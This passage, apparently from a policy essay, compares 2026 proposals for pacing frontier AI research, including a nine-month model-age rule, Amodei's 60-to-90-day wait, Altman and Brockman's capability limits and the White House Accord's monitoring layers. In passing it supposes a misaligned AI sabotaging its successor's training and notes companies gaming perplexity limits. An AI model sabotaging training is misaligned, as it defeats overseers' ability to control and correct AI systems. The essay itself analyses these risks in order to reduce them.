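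They also cite reasons to doubt that victory would be decisive. Some analysts think superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to such efforts. A loser that kept its nuclear weapons could refuse an order to shut down its AI. The saving of 0.31 would then disappear, while the extra danger from hurrying would remain.

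Plan A isn't decisive for most of its duration either. It is a pause that has to last through several changes of government, until governments trust aligned AIs to keep the peace. Both routes rely on aligned AI to end the danger, but Plan A allows about ten more years to build it.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI research. Several proposals followed. None of them would shorten the time the world is exposed to the hazards of the race, and most would lengthen it to allow more safety work before each new step.

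| Proposal | Time spent at each level | Safety work before the next step | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only with AI at least nine months old | Longer | More | American companies, by law |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Slightly longer | More | Frontier companies, by law |
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Longer, until safeguards are ready | As much as the safeguards need | Companies that agree |
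| White House Accord | No rule | Perhaps more | Six companies, voluntarily |

One of four options that AI Futures Project offered in August would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would be a small burden if progress were slow, but it would slow an intelligence explosion considerably. It would also delay when a misaligned AI could sabotage its successor's training. Customers would get each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to adapt but also expose everyone to the model during those months.

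The other options are a temporary ban on training stronger models, a rule on how companies divide their computing power, and the limit on monthly risk. The second might require a company to use 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, because their rivals could use the results. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should begin with rules of this kind at home and then invite China to match them.

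In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a shorter version of the nine-month rule. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, independent evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

If four such models were developed during the dangerous stretch, the waits would total eight to twelve months, a substantial addition to an 18-month race but less than Kokotajlo thinks necessary. The real delay would probably be shorter, because older models could keep helping with research during the waits. The wait would be most useful if companies spent it testing the new model in confinement. If they sold it to customers straight away, state hazard would accumulate before the tests were finished. American legislation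 also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, although they would have less to copy.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a plan less tied to the calendar. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan is close to the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, in which companies advance only as fast as safety does. It adds safety work at every step, however long that takes, but existing systems remain in use in the meantime.

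It also requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected a few days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If Kaplan is right, companies could stay within the limit while their systems kept getting more dangerous. The limits would also need to cover every serious competitor, because companies that refused could use the time to catch up.

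The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these proposals that companies have adopted. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Gan describes its four layers: controls that monitor each company's models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

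Gan expects no slowdown from the audits, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. If the audits made safety research more productive, the risk would fall, but in Gan's model a faster race would cancel about 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. The model leaves out the monitoring itself, which might also prevent accidents.

The signatories say it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. That would make them compulsory, but companies could still choose their own speed. A shared speed limit would raise a problem under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise such concerns. Gan suggests that regulators treat agreements about pace and safety differently from those about prices or output, but does not argue that exempting pace and safety agreements from competition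 law would be harmless.
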